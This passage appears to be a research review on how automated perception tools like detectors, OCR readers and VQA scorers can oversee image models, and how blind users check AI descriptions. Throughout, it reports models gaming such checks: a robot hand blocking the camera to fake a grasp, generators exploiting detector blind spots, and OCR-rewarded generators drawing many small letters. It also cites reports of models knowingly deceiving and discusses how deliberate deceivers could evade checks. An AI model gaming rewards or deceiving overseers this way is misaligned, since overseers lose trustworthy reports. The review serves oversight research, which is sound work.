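Argos also compares the final answer with a known correct one ($R_{\text{acc}}$, which is 0 or 1), and a larger model scores how well the reasoning supports the answer ($R_{\text{reasoning}}$). With the weights used in the main training run, the total is

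$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\\[4pt] \dfrac{1+R_{\text{spatial}}+0.1\,R_{\text{reasoning}}}{2.1} & \text{if the answer is right}\end{cases}$$

If the reasoning scores 0.9, a right answer gets a reward of 0.52 when every point misses and almost 1 when every point hits. The tools can therefore nearly double the reward for a right answer, but they can't make up for a wrong one. This is a sensible safeguard against exploiting the detector, but an overseer needs the correct answer to use it, and one who can't see the image rarely has it.

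The spatial reward also has a weakness that the safeguard reduces but does not remove. The model under training chooses the detector's search term and how many points to give. If it calls a coat "person" and the detector agrees, a point on the coat scores 1. One safe point on the forklift earns the same average as ten correct points on harder objects.

The trained model scored 49.7% on HallusionBench, a test of visual hallucination, compared with 45.8% for the model it started from. Part of that gain may come from extra training on curated examples. A smaller experiment started from one already fine-tuned model and isolated the effect of the tools. Adding the spatial reward to a reward for right answers improved results on four of eight benchmarks, left one unchanged and lowered three. Scores rose slightly on HallusionBench, from 48.0% to 48.7%, and on SugarCrepe, another hallucination test,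 from 86.7% to 87.5%. They fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.9%, on CounterCurate, which mostly tests left against right and up against down.

Tan and colleagues argue that combining several rewards reduces reward hacking. When they rewarded only right answers in a small counting experiment, the model's pointing accuracy dropped rapidly, and so did its performance on other kinds of question. This shows that pointing gets worse when it isn't rewarded, but it doesn't show that a model rewarded by a detector will avoid exploiting the detector's mistakes. Their mathematical case for combining noisy rewards assumes that their random errors are independent, but different vision systems often fail on the same images.

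### When the model controls the view

In an early example, a simulated robot learned to change the evidence its evaluators saw. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips and judged which showed better behaviour. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the reward. OpenAI's post about the same research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

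The people judging these clips could see, but they were misled because a single camera angle gave them too little information about depth. A detector would probably have done no better, since the box around the hand would have overlapped the box around the object in either case.

More judgements of the same kind wouldn't have fixed the problem. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, and random errors tend to average out over many comparisons. But people who mistake a hand in front of an object for a grasp make the same error every time. Collecting new comparisons throughout training did stop models from exploiting weaknesses in the network that predicted people's choices, but in the robot's case the network could have predicted those choices perfectly and still rewarded the false grasp. OpenAI solved the problem by adding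 thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

The warehouse robot that chooses its own camera angles can similarly gain by hiding a person near the forklift if its reward drops whenever a tool reports one, even if the robot isn't responsible for the danger. In one of Lang and colleagues' mathematical examples, the trained policy hides bad luck it had no control over.

### Image generators trained on a detector's score

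A model that generates images controls every pixel the tool receives. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of several rewards:

- **Grounding DINO**, the open-vocabulary detector, rewarded images in which it found what the prompt asked for.
- **HPS**, a model trained on people's choices between images, rewarded images that people would probably prefer.
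- **ORM**, a fine-tuned multimodal model, rewarded images that it judged to match the prompt.
- **HPS and Grounding DINO** together formed a fourth reward.

Each generator improved mainly on the kind of measure it was trained on. When the detector was the reward, Janus-Pro's detector score rose steadily, but its scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. Its scenes became simpler and centred on objects, presumably because a large, isolated object is easy to detect. When HPS was the reward, the colours became vivid and unrealistic, and the images matched their prompts less well.

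All four rewards left the generator producing structural faults, which Hong and colleagues call artifacts. These included bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. A detector can still recognize a bent racket as a racket. To measure how well the rewards detect artifacts, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but people had judged one to be sound and the other to contain an artifact. In the table, accuracy counts a tie as half right.

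| Reward | Sound image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ImageReward, another preference model | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

When the detector scored the two images differently, it favoured the one without the flaw in 46 of 59 cases, or 78%. The problem was that it scored them equally in another 143 cases. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", for example, it gave both images the maximum score of 1.0. Reinforcement learning works from differences in reward, so a tie does not train the generator to avoid the flawed image. The detector's report would not reveal the flaw to a text-only overseer either.

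Combining HPS with the detector produced steadier, more moderate gains on both scores, but the oversaturated colours and the artifacts remained. Hong and colleagues then built ArtifactReward, the last row of the table. It asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the relative probability of "no" as the score:

$$R_{\text{artifact}}=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

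An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images. If those images overlap with the 202 test pairs, the accuracy of 0.80 is an overestimate.

The evidence on whether training on the detector made the generator worse overall is mixed. WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o scores images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics, gives these results for two sizes of Janus-Pro:

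| Training reward | Overall, 1 billion parameters | Realism, 1 billion | Overall, 7 billion parameters | Realism, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.278 | 0.355 | 0.469 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.451 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.410 | 0.469 | 0.517 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.481 | 0.516 | 0.570 |
| Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.382 | 0.555 | 0.494 | 0.630 |

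Training on the detector alone made the smaller generator better at matching prompts and improved its images in other ways. GPT-4o's aesthetic score for them rose from 0.379 to 0.440, even though the automatic aesthetic scores that the researchers tracked during training fell. The larger generator gained almost nothing overall and lost some realism. The weaker model gained more, as also happens when a detector corrects models' descriptions. A generator can therefore exploit a detector's blind spots and still improve on balance, at least if it was poor to begin with.

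Adding ArtifactReward raised realism, as scored by GPT-4o, at both sizes. This is better evidence than a rise in ArtifactReward's own score would be, because GPT-4o is a separate model from the one inside ArtifactReward. But vision-language evaluators often miss damage to images, and longer or stronger training could teach a generator to exploit ArtifactReward as well.

### Many small letters and one large reward

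Training against text readers has caused similar failures. In *Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages*, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator to draw letters in the style of a film poster. The reward was the probability an OCR program assigned to the intended letter. The generator began filling the image with several small copies of the letter, which raised the reward without producing a usable design.

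Choi and colleagues repaired this by multiplying the reward by a penalty that depends on $n$, the number of characters detected:

$$d(n)=e^{-(n-1)}$$

The model receives the full reward for one letter, 37% of it for two and less than 2% for five. This fix targets one known trick, and the same OCR program counts the letters, so a copy it misses does not reduce the reward. The researchers sensibly used a different OCR program for the final evaluation.

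The damage can be harder to notice than extra letters. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), training the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 with an OCR reward raised its text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91, but expert raters judged its images worse than the original model's in aesthetics and quality. An overseer who received only the OCR results would have read about a large improvement. The text probably was more legible, but OCR doesn't measure the quality of the rest of the image.

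Mao and colleagues tried two fixes. With a penalty for moving too far from the original model, text accuracy rose only to 0.80. Adding a reward for similarity to good reference images kept it at 0.91, and raters preferred the aesthetics of the resulting images to those from OCR training alone in 85.3% of comparisons. But the researchers found that OCR training still slightly harmed aesthetics compared with the untrained model. The reference images came from another generator, so the second fix requires a source of good images for the same prompts.

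For rewards based on human preference, Mao and colleagues also compared the average score of the generator's images with that of the reference images. If the generator's images scored higher, they treated the reward as possibly hacked and retrained it. An overseer who can't see could run the same check, since it needs only the two averages. The check can raise a false alarm if the generator's images really are better than the references, and it can miss a generator that exploits the reward without outscoring them.

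### Inputs crafted to mislead

People can also search on purpose for the weaknesses in a tool that training can expose by accident. Robustness researchers have repeatedly shown that deliberate changes to an image, some too slight for a person to notice, can make detectors miss objects or report the wrong ones. They have found similar weaknesses in text readers. Altered audio can make speech recognisers return a transcript completely different from what a listener hears.

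An input crafted to cause errors in one model sometimes causes errors in others too, an effect called transfer. Transfer varies widely. It tends to be more common between models with similar components or training data, and researchers have often found it unreliable between speech recognisers. An input that works in the laboratory may also fail after someone prints the image, photographs it again or plays the recording through a loudspeaker. An overseer therefore can't assume that a second tool will catch a crafted input, or that it will fail in the same way as the first.

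These findings concern deliberate attempts to mislead a model, so their success rates don't predict how often ordinary training will produce the same effect. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that image generators are more prone to reward hacking when training uses detailed information from inside the reward model as well as its scores. Keeping a tool's internals out of training may therefore help, but it isn't enough, because the generator that drew many small letters had received only scores.

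When the overseen model only describes a photograph, the risk comes from other people. Someone in the warehouse could wear a pattern that might fool both the detector and the overseen model.

### Reward hacking and deliberate deception

Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" when a policy makes the overseer overestimate its results more than a reference policy would, and scores better as a result. The definition doesn't require the model to intend to deceive. The robot hand fits it, though nothing in the experiment suggests that the robot represented what people believed, since a reward for clips that looked like grasping was enough to produce the behaviour.

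Deliberate deception would also require the model to represent what is true, expect the overseer to believe something else, and choose its output for that reason. For example, a describing model would be deliberately deceiving the overseer if it had recognised a third worker but reported two people because it expected the detector to miss the third.

Researchers have observed reward hacking when human judges saw only one camera angle, and when detectors and text readers supplied the reward for training image generators. None of these experiments shows a model deliberately deceiving a perception tool, but models have deceived in other settings. Lang and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its o1 model sometimes knowingly gave false information or left out important facts, and a simulated environment in which GPT-4 behaved deceptively.

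An overseer can't tell a learned trick from deliberate deception using the tools' reports alone, because a false claim that a detector confirms looks the same whatever produced it. The difference affects the remedy. Adding depth cues or a penalty for extra letters removes the advantage of a particular trick, but a model that deliberately deceives its overseer might avoid the trick when it expects a check and use it again when it doesn't.

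## Keeping the tools accurate as the overseen model changes

A perception tool can become less reliable even if nobody trains a model against it, because the overseen model's output changes while the tool stays the same. Error rates measured on the old output may not apply to the new output. The best-documented case is a scorer for image generators that increasingly rejected good pictures.

### How GenEval fell behind

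In 2023, Ghosh and colleagues built GenEval, a detector-based scorer for images made from short prompts such as "a photo of three apples". It agreed with people 83% of the time, nearly as often as two people agreed with each other (88%). On the 860 images where all five annotators gave the same verdict, it matched them 91% of the time. Developers of new generators then adopted it widely, often reporting gains of 2 or 3 points.

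In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the scorer still worked. They ran eight generators on GenEval's 553 prompts, and six of them again on longer, more detailed versions of the prompts. Three people judged every image, producing 23,226 annotations. They answered separate questions about whether the image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so that an ugly but correct image would not count as a mismatch. The table gives the results for the original prompts.

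| Generator | GenEval's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8% | 75.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of the human scores for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. GenEval also ranked Gemini below Bagel and Qwen-Image, while people ranked Gemini first. With the longer prompts, people scored Gemini at 96.7% and GenEval scored it at 82.1%, so GenEval made it look as if the test could still measure much more progress when it had almost no room left.

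Kamath and colleagues trace the errors to the COCO photographs the detector was trained on. These usually show a dining table from above, with chairs or people around it. When Bagel drew a correct dining table, the detector labelled it a bench, with a score of 0.86. When Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird, probably because COCO's toothbrushes are in bathrooms and its birds are in the sky. Pictures from newer generators look less like COCO photographs than pictures from older generators did.

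These errors are the opposite of reward hacking, because the tool rejected good work. An overseer who couldn't see the images would have concluded that Gemini failed on a quarter of the prompts, when people found it failed on about 7%. Training on these scores would probably have pushed a generator back towards pictures that resemble COCO.

### Better generators can widen the gap on their own

Part of the gap would have appeared even if the detector had stayed equally accurate. Suppose the tool accepts a share $h$ of correct images and a share $f$ of incorrect ones. If a generator is right on a share $H$ of prompts, the tool's score for it is

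$$R = hH + f(1-H)$$

The figures for the two oldest generators fit $h\approx 0.80$ and $f\approx 0.19$. At those rates, wrong rejections and wrong acceptances nearly cancel for a generator that is right about half the time. A generator that is right 93.1% of the time produces few incorrect images to accept by mistake, so its predicted score is only 76.0%, close to Gemini's actual 75.4%. Two generators are too few for a reliable fit, and the same rates predict 75.6% for Qwen-Image, whose actual score is 81.4%. Still, the growing gap doesn't by itself prove that the detector got worse at judging individual images.

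The 2023 results also suggest that GenEval was too strict from the start. Ghosh and colleagues' annotators scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 57%, compared with GenEval's 50%, and IF-XL, a better generator, at 72%, compared with GenEval's 61%.

The result for an overseer is much the same whichever explanation is right. With the fitted rates, about 15% of GenEval's rejections would be wrong for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and about 77% for the newer Gemini, so a rejection is much weaker evidence of an error when the image comes from Gemini.

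Kamath and colleagues found clearer signs of real deterioration in another kind of scorer. VQAScore rates an image by the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the whole prompt. They tested it with three Qwen models released between August 2024 and September 2025. They measured how well each ranked correct images above incorrect ones (AUROC), which doesn't depend directly on how many images are correct. Each Qwen model did well on generators released before it and progressively worse on later ones. Later generators may make subtler mistakes, but a newer Qwen model did well on generators where an older one did poorly.

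### Audits that cover only the rejections

Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, found the same problem with a newer image system. The system, also called EPIC, checks a generated image with several tools, then edits it or generates another until one passes. GenEval rejected 227 of EPIC's images, but GPT-5.5 reviewed them and judged that 190 (84%) matched their prompts. Those 190 included images of a blue carrot and a black teddy bear that GenEval's detector had failed to find.

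If nearly all the images GenEval accepted were right, it rejected only about 9% of the good images, not 84%. This estimate assumes a total of about 2,200 images, which is implied by the published percentages. Nobody audited the accepted images, so we can't tell from the review how often GenEval confirms something false, and the review isn't enough reason to lower the detector's cut-off. The auditor was itself a model, and could share mistakes with the image system or with the tools that approved its images.

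Fixed scorers for written answers have a similar problem. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) used a text-only judge to review answers that benchmarks' official scorers had marked wrong. On ST-VQA, which asks about text in photographs, the judge found 28–48% of these answers acceptable, depending on the model that gave them. Counting those as correct would raise the models' scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. This audit, too, checked only rejected answers and relied on a model to judge them.

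### Old photographs and new claims

When the overseen model only describes photographs, a new version can make different claims about the same pictures. An older model might report a forklift and two people in a warehouse, while its successor also mentions a fire extinguisher on the far wall. Suppose the overseer checks claims with a detector that finds 70% of large objects and 30% of small ones. If small objects make up 10% of the true claims, the detector confirms 66% of all true claims. If the new model's descriptions raise that share to 50%, the detector confirms only 50%, even though the detector and the warehouse are the same.

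The model's false claims can also change. A better model no longer invents a ladder on an empty wall, but it may still mistake a coat for a person, as the detector does. The model then makes fewer false claims, but the tool confirms a larger share of them. This change is more dangerous than GenEval's because it makes the overseer too trusting.

### Tools that developers use only for checking

One remedy is to keep some tools out of training and use them only to check the result. EPIC shows how such held-out tools can help. It doesn't train the generator, but it regenerates images until they pass certain tools' checks, which also favours images that pass by mistake. Mun and colleagues therefore scored the images with other tools. On GenEval 2's prompts, VQAScore rose from 0.825 for the first image to 0.880 for the one EPIC selected. But the score from Q-Align, which rates image quality without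 using the prompt, fell slightly, from 4.825 to 4.793 out of 5. On another set of 200 prompts, EPIC's images scored lower on two models of human preference than those the generator made without it.

Keeping a tool out of training deprives developers of a useful training signal. A held-out tool also loses some of its value with use, because a developer who keeps releasing whichever model version scores best on it is selecting for versions that benefit from its mistakes. A held-out tool can also still drift, since the explanation for GenEval's errors doesn't depend on anyone having trained against GenEval.

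### Several unlike tools

EPIC uses SAM 3 to find and count objects, an image-text matching model to check colours and materials, a depth estimator to check relations such as "behind", and a vision-language model mainly to check written text and actions. When Mun and colleagues had the vision-language model do all the checking, the share of prompts satisfied, as estimated by GenEval 2's automatic scorer, fell from 71.5% to 63.7%. However, the separate tools rejected images more often, so EPIC generated or edited 13.6 images per prompt with them, compared with 5.75 with the single model. The extra attempts may explain part of the separate tools' higher score.

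These newer tools also often rejected requirements that the images met. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 1,000 of EPIC's 32,510 recorded decisions, this time including both confirmations and rejections. When the tools confirmed a requirement, they were right 91.7% of the time, but they confirmed only 61.8% of the requirements that the images met. For requirements about actions, that second figure was 36.7%.

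An overseer with several tools can also notice a possible change in their accuracy without labelled images. If two tools begin to disagree more often after the overseen model is updated, the error rate of at least one has probably changed. This check can fail if both tools were trained on the same old photographs and start making the same new errors. But using more tools takes more upkeep. EPIC has separate cut-offs for objects, attributes, actions and spatial relations, and each may need resetting when the images change.

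### Replacing tools on a schedule

Replacing an old tool can greatly improve the evidence. *NegT2IBench* (2026) compared automatic judges with people on 600 images generated from prompts with negation. People accepted 206. The table compares an older question-answering model, mPLUG, with the newer Qwen3-VL-32B.

| Judge | Good images accepted | Bad images accepted | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
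|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG | 36 of 206 (17%) | 17 of 394 (4%) | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 169 of 206 (82%) | 32 of 394 (8%) | 10 |

The older model made fewer false confirmations because it rejected almost everything. An overseer who counted only false confirmations would have kept the worse tool. Compared with the older model, Qwen3-VL-32B gives stronger evidence that an image is good when it accepts it, and much stronger evidence that an image is bad when it rejects it.

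Ghosh and colleagues designed GenEval so that developers could upgrade its detector and colour classifier separately. But scores from before and after an upgrade aren't comparable, so the overseer needs to run the old and new tools on the same images for a while. Otherwise, the overseer can't tell whether a jump in the score came from the model or the tool. Kamath and colleagues advise against closed models such as GPT-4o because their owners can change or withdraw them at any time, even when the overseer hasn't planned to replace the tool. Open models with fixed weights avoid this problem.

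Marjit and colleagues found a cheaper way to replace evaluators. They trained small ones, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, on 250,000 examples that a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, had written and scored. The images came from 36 generators, and training used no human ratings. Across 11 benchmarks, the small evaluators agreed with people better overall than existing evaluators did. A developer could repeat this whenever new generators appear, but the small evaluators probably learn the large model's mistakes too, which makes them a poor check on an overseen model from the Qwen family.

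### Smaller claims

Kamath and colleagues' own remedy is to ask smaller questions. Their scorer, Soft-TIFA, asks a vision-language model one question about each object, attribute, count and relation in the prompt. It records the probability $p_i$ that the model gives to the right answer and combines the $N$ probabilities in two ways:

$$\mathrm{AM}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i \qquad \mathrm{GM}=\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\Bigr)^{1/N}$$

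The arithmetic mean estimates the fraction of parts that are right, and the geometric mean is low if any part is wrong. One prompt called for four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows. The judge gave five of the seven parts a probability near 1 of being right and gave both counts a probability near 0, so the arithmetic mean was 0.71 and the geometric mean was 0.01.

The table compares the geometric mean with VQAScore's single question about the whole prompt. The figures are AUROCs as percentages, measured against human judgements.

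| Judge | One question about the whole prompt | One question per part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (August 2024) | 87.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) | 88.1 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-VL (September 2025) | 92.4 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2 | 90.6 |

The oldest Qwen model did slightly better with small questions than the newest one did with a single large question. Splitting the prompt thus helped about as much as a year of progress in the judge, at least within the Qwen family, but GPT-4o did slightly better with the single question. TIFA, an earlier method that has a language model write the questions and marks each answer right or wrong, scored 91.6 with Qwen3-VL. Small questions also reduced the loss of accuracy on later generators, though Kamath and colleagues warn that the same drift could still appear over a longer period.

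A scorer with a high AUROC ranks images well, but its average can still differ from the true success rate. People judged that Gemini satisfied 31.0% of GenEval 2's prompts, but its average geometric mean was 44.6. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two figures were 2.5% and 5.2. An overseer who read the geometric mean as a success rate would therefore overrate Gemini, the newer generator, by 13.6 points and Stable Diffusion 2.1 by 2.7. On verbs such as "chasing", the judge instead underrated recent generators, giving four of them an average of 31.4, while people gave them 65.0.

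Using small questions also takes more computation, with up to ten questions per image in GenEval 2, and the questions have to be written. GenEval 2 builds its prompts from templates, so it can generate a question for every part automatically. This is harder for prompts written as ordinary sentences. GPT-5.6 Sol judged that EPIC's language model captured every requirement in 97.6% of GenEval 2's prompts but in only 73.5% of a more varied set.

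### Random checks by people who can see

All of these remedies rely on error rates that someone has to measure, and the most direct way is for sighted people to check a random sample. Suppose the overseer thinks a tool confirms about 10% of the model's false claims and wants to estimate the rate to within 3 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The number of false claims needed is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}=\frac{1.96^2\times0.1\times0.9}{0.03^2}\approx 385$$

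where $p$ is the expected rate and $E$ is the margin of error. Nobody knows in advance which claims are false, so people have to check many more claims to find that many. The better the model, the more they have to check.

| Margin of error | False claims needed | Claims to check if 10% are false | Claims to check if 2% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | 350 | 1,750 |
| ±5 points | 139 | 1,390 | 6,950 |
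| ±3 points | 385 | 3,850 | 19,250 |

At 20 seconds per claim, checking 3,850 claims takes one person about 21 hours. The formula also assumes that the tool's errors are independent, so it is better to take one claim from each of many photographs than several from one.

Published checks are often smaller. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) had people check 150 of its scorer's decisions about which of two images better matched a prompt, and they agreed with 84.7%. With a sample that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 90%. *SANEval* (2026) used a much larger check, in which four experts reviewed 24,012 boxes. They recorded whether each false box came from the detector or from the language model that verified its output, so a developer can see which part to replace. But reviewing only the boxes a detector returned can't reveal the objects it missed.

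An overseer with a smaller budget can check a random sample of only the claims that the tool confirmed. This estimates the share of confirmed claims that are false, without the need to collect hundreds of false claims first. If none of the $n$ sampled claims is false, the true share is probably below $3/n$, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Finding no false claims in a sample of 300 therefore suggests a share below 1%. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) applied the rule to 25 cases in which a language-model judge seemed to have raised a false alarm about a written answer. None was a genuine false alarm, but with so few cases the true share of genuine false alarms could still be as high as about 12%.

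In 22 of those 25 cases, the judge had caught a real error that the study's labels didn't cover, and in two the label was wrong. Mistakes by sighted checkers can distort the results in the same way. Suppose 90% of 1,000 claims are true, the tool confirms 85% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and the checkers label 2% of claims wrongly. They will call 116 claims false, of which 18 are true. The tool will confirm about 25 of the 116, so its false-confirmation rate will look like 22% instead of 10%. A second person should therefore check every apparent false confirmation. Even on simple questions, Kamath and colleagues' three annotators all agreed on only 85% of images.

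The claims must come from the current model's output, because the tool's error rate depends on which false claims the model makes. If sighted people had checked GenEval only on Stable Diffusion 2.1, they would have found its average score almost right and missed its error for Gemini. The sample should also be random, because a sample of complaints or rejections overrepresents one kind of error. The tool should be run on the sample with the same queries and cut-offs as in the overseer's everyday checks.

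Each major update to the model therefore calls for a new sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false confirmations from 10% to 15%, an overseer needs nearly 700 false claims from each version, which few have the resources to collect. Large changes can be detected with much smaller samples. A check of 100 randomly chosen Gemini images would very probably have revealed GenEval's 17.7-point error.

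## How blind people check machine descriptions

Blind people who use description apps already do the overseer's job when they photograph something, receive a description, and decide whether to act on it. Researchers have interviewed them about how they check descriptions and, in a few experiments, counted the errors they catch.

### Checking by context, touch and other people

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people who used such apps daily or weekly. One had low vision and the rest were blind, about half of them with some perception of light. All 26 used Microsoft's Seeing AI, which reads text and names objects, and seven also used Be My AI, which runs on GPT-4 and answers follow-up questions.

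Many blind participants had learned where the apps fail by trying them in places they knew, where a mistake would do little harm. One participant tried Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. Such trials are an informal version of measuring a tool's error rate on labelled images.

Participants also used context to catch errors. They knew that "dot corn" in a web address meant "dot com" and that "Heetos" were Cheetos. This works only when the error is noticeable. Seeing AI read "10/01" on a work document as October 1st when the deadline was January 10th. The raw characters would have shown that the date was ambiguous. An overseer should therefore ask a text reader for the raw characters as well as any interpretation.

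Touch and hearing provide evidence that doesn't come through the camera. When an app suggested that a package might hold an ice pop or an ice cream bar, one participant could feel corn on the cob through the wrapping. Others shook cans to tell beans from tomatoes.

Participants asked sighted people they trusted about important matters and whoever was nearby about minor ones. A teacher who had never come across a vending machine in a school staff room doubted Be My AI when it reported one there, but a colleague confirmed the report. Background knowledge can therefore make an overseer doubt a true claim as well as catch a false one.

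People also check descriptions by taking more photographs or using other tools. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) describes one participant who took several shots of the same thing, and another who scanned a can's barcode and then checked whether the app's description matched. The barcode is a particularly good check because a scanner decodes a printed number, so it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a vision model.

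### When a second tool cannot settle the question

One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants wanted a particular setting on a grill and asked Be My AI for the order of the buttons. The participant already knew roughly how the buttons were laid out and could tell that the answer was wrong. Seeing AI, the obvious second tool, is designed to read text, but the buttons were marked with symbols. It would find no text whatever order the buttons were in, so an empty result would be no evidence for or against Be My AI's answer. The participant knew this, but a less experienced overseer might take an empty result as evidence that the answer was wrong.

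Two tools can also disagree, and the user may not be able to tell which is right. Another participant photographed a room, got "clock" from one app and "hat" from the other, and was unsure whether either object was there.

Blind people can sometimes test a claim without another look at the picture. A participant asked Be My AI to read the extension number on an office phone, dialled the number, and reached the school counsellor instead.

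Questioning the app's answer is a much weaker test. In *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 11 blind people used Be My AI for ten days. When it gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, one of them asked whether the price was $69.99. The app gave correct answers after challenges like this, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had analyzed the image again or simply agreed with the user. In the earlier interviews, however, Be My AI kept calling a white cane a hiking pole after the cane's owner questioned the description. A safer method is to take a new photograph and ask for the price without suggesting one.

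### About half of the errors caught

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) measured how well these checks work. Twelve blind and low-vision people each received 15 grocery items at home and used a phone app to identify every item twice. The app named the item or, when its confidence was low, answered "Don't know", in which case the participant took another photograph. Participants judged whether each label was right and how sure they were. They had more to go on than an overseer with only a description, because they could handle the items throughout and four of them, who were legally blind, may have had some useful sight.

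The app was right 76% of the time, and participants caught 49% of its errors on average. The table shows the average number of judgements of each kind per participant.

| | Participant accepted the label | Participant rejected the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label was right | 21.83 | 0.83 |
| Label was wrong | 3.67 | 3.17 |

By these averages, participants accepted about 96% of the right labels and 54% of the wrong ones. An acceptance therefore raises the probability that a label is right only from 77% to 86% (a likelihood ratio of 1.8). A rejection is much more informative. It was about 13 times as likely when the label was wrong as when it was right, so a label that a blind person rejects is probably wrong.

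Most of the difficulty came from items that feel alike, such as cans of Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. A mix-up between diced tomatoes and chicken broth was easy to notice because the broth is more liquid. Products with similar packaging often look alike too, so touch and a camera can fail on the same pairs. One participant noticed that the app had confused two flavours of sparkling water only because it had given both cans the same name.

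The participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether a label was correct. They were certain or very certain in 90% of the cases where they rightly accepted a label, and in 84% of the cases where they wrongly accepted one. Repeating the task cut their average decision time from 6.8 to 4.2 seconds but did not help them catch more errors. They caught 51% the first time and 46% the second, which is not a significant difference.

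Eight of the twelve participants still disagreed that errors were hard to identify, perhaps because people don't know about the errors they miss. In earlier interviews, the same participants had discussed 20 pairings of a person with an app, and in nine of these the person never checked the app's output. One participant said that if Seeing AI reported a $5 bill, he believed it.

This was a small study of an app that chose among 15 objects. Modern models make different errors, and make them within longer descriptions, so the 49% figure is not an estimate for current apps.

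### More accurate apps and more trust

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday use of a more capable app, based on GPT-4o. Over two weeks, 20 experienced users made 551 diary entries and rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average.

Users were right to trust the app's first descriptions, which scored an average of 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy. But about 22% of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong, rising to 34.6% for questions about text and graphics. Many of these errors were hard to notice, such as giving a medicine dose as 200mg instead of 100mg. Users asked follow-up questions about some of their most serious needs, including medicines and allergens.

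In an earlier study by the same group, an older captioning model averaged only 1.96 out of 3 for accuracy, and its users were often sceptical. People seem to have trusted the better descriptions more, which is reasonable, but a good first description may also lead them to trust the less reliable answers that follow. The study didn't test this directly. GPT-4o has since had several successors, so the error rates may now be lower.

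Other recent studies found more caution. Participants in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study trusted the app with food and clothing but preferred sighted help for medicines. One asked about colours several times and trusted answers that stayed the same, although a model can repeat a mistake. Another trusted the app to read the text on packages because she assumed it wouldn't invent any. However, Asadi and colleagues found that leading models readily describe images they never received.

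A blind person can be wary of AI descriptions and still not know which claim to doubt. The people interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (2026) were generally wary, but one caught a wrong measurement only by already knowing the subject. The app had given no sign of uncertainty.

### Showing where descriptions disagree

Chen and colleagues tested whether an app could provide that missing signal by comparing several descriptions. They used nine images that they expected to cause trouble. Some had complicated layouts, such as maps and charts, some were badly taken photographs, and some came with questions of taste, such as whether a room looked good. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each described every image three times, giving nine descriptions per image. The prototype could show their disagreements in three ways:

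- **A list** gave all nine descriptions in full.
- **A merged description** combined them into one text and kept the competing versions, as in a table with a "marble or glass or wood" top.
- **A summary** briefly listed what the models agreed on, what they disagreed on, and what only one of them mentioned.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, split the nine descriptions into single facts, grouped the facts about the same thing, and wrote the merged description and the summary.

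Fifteen blind and low-vision people took part. Each had a single description for three images, the list for three, and the merged description with the summary for the other three. They had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that were false, speculative or matters of opinion. The table shows the results, excluding four irrelevant comments.

| | Single description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
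|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image, on average | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
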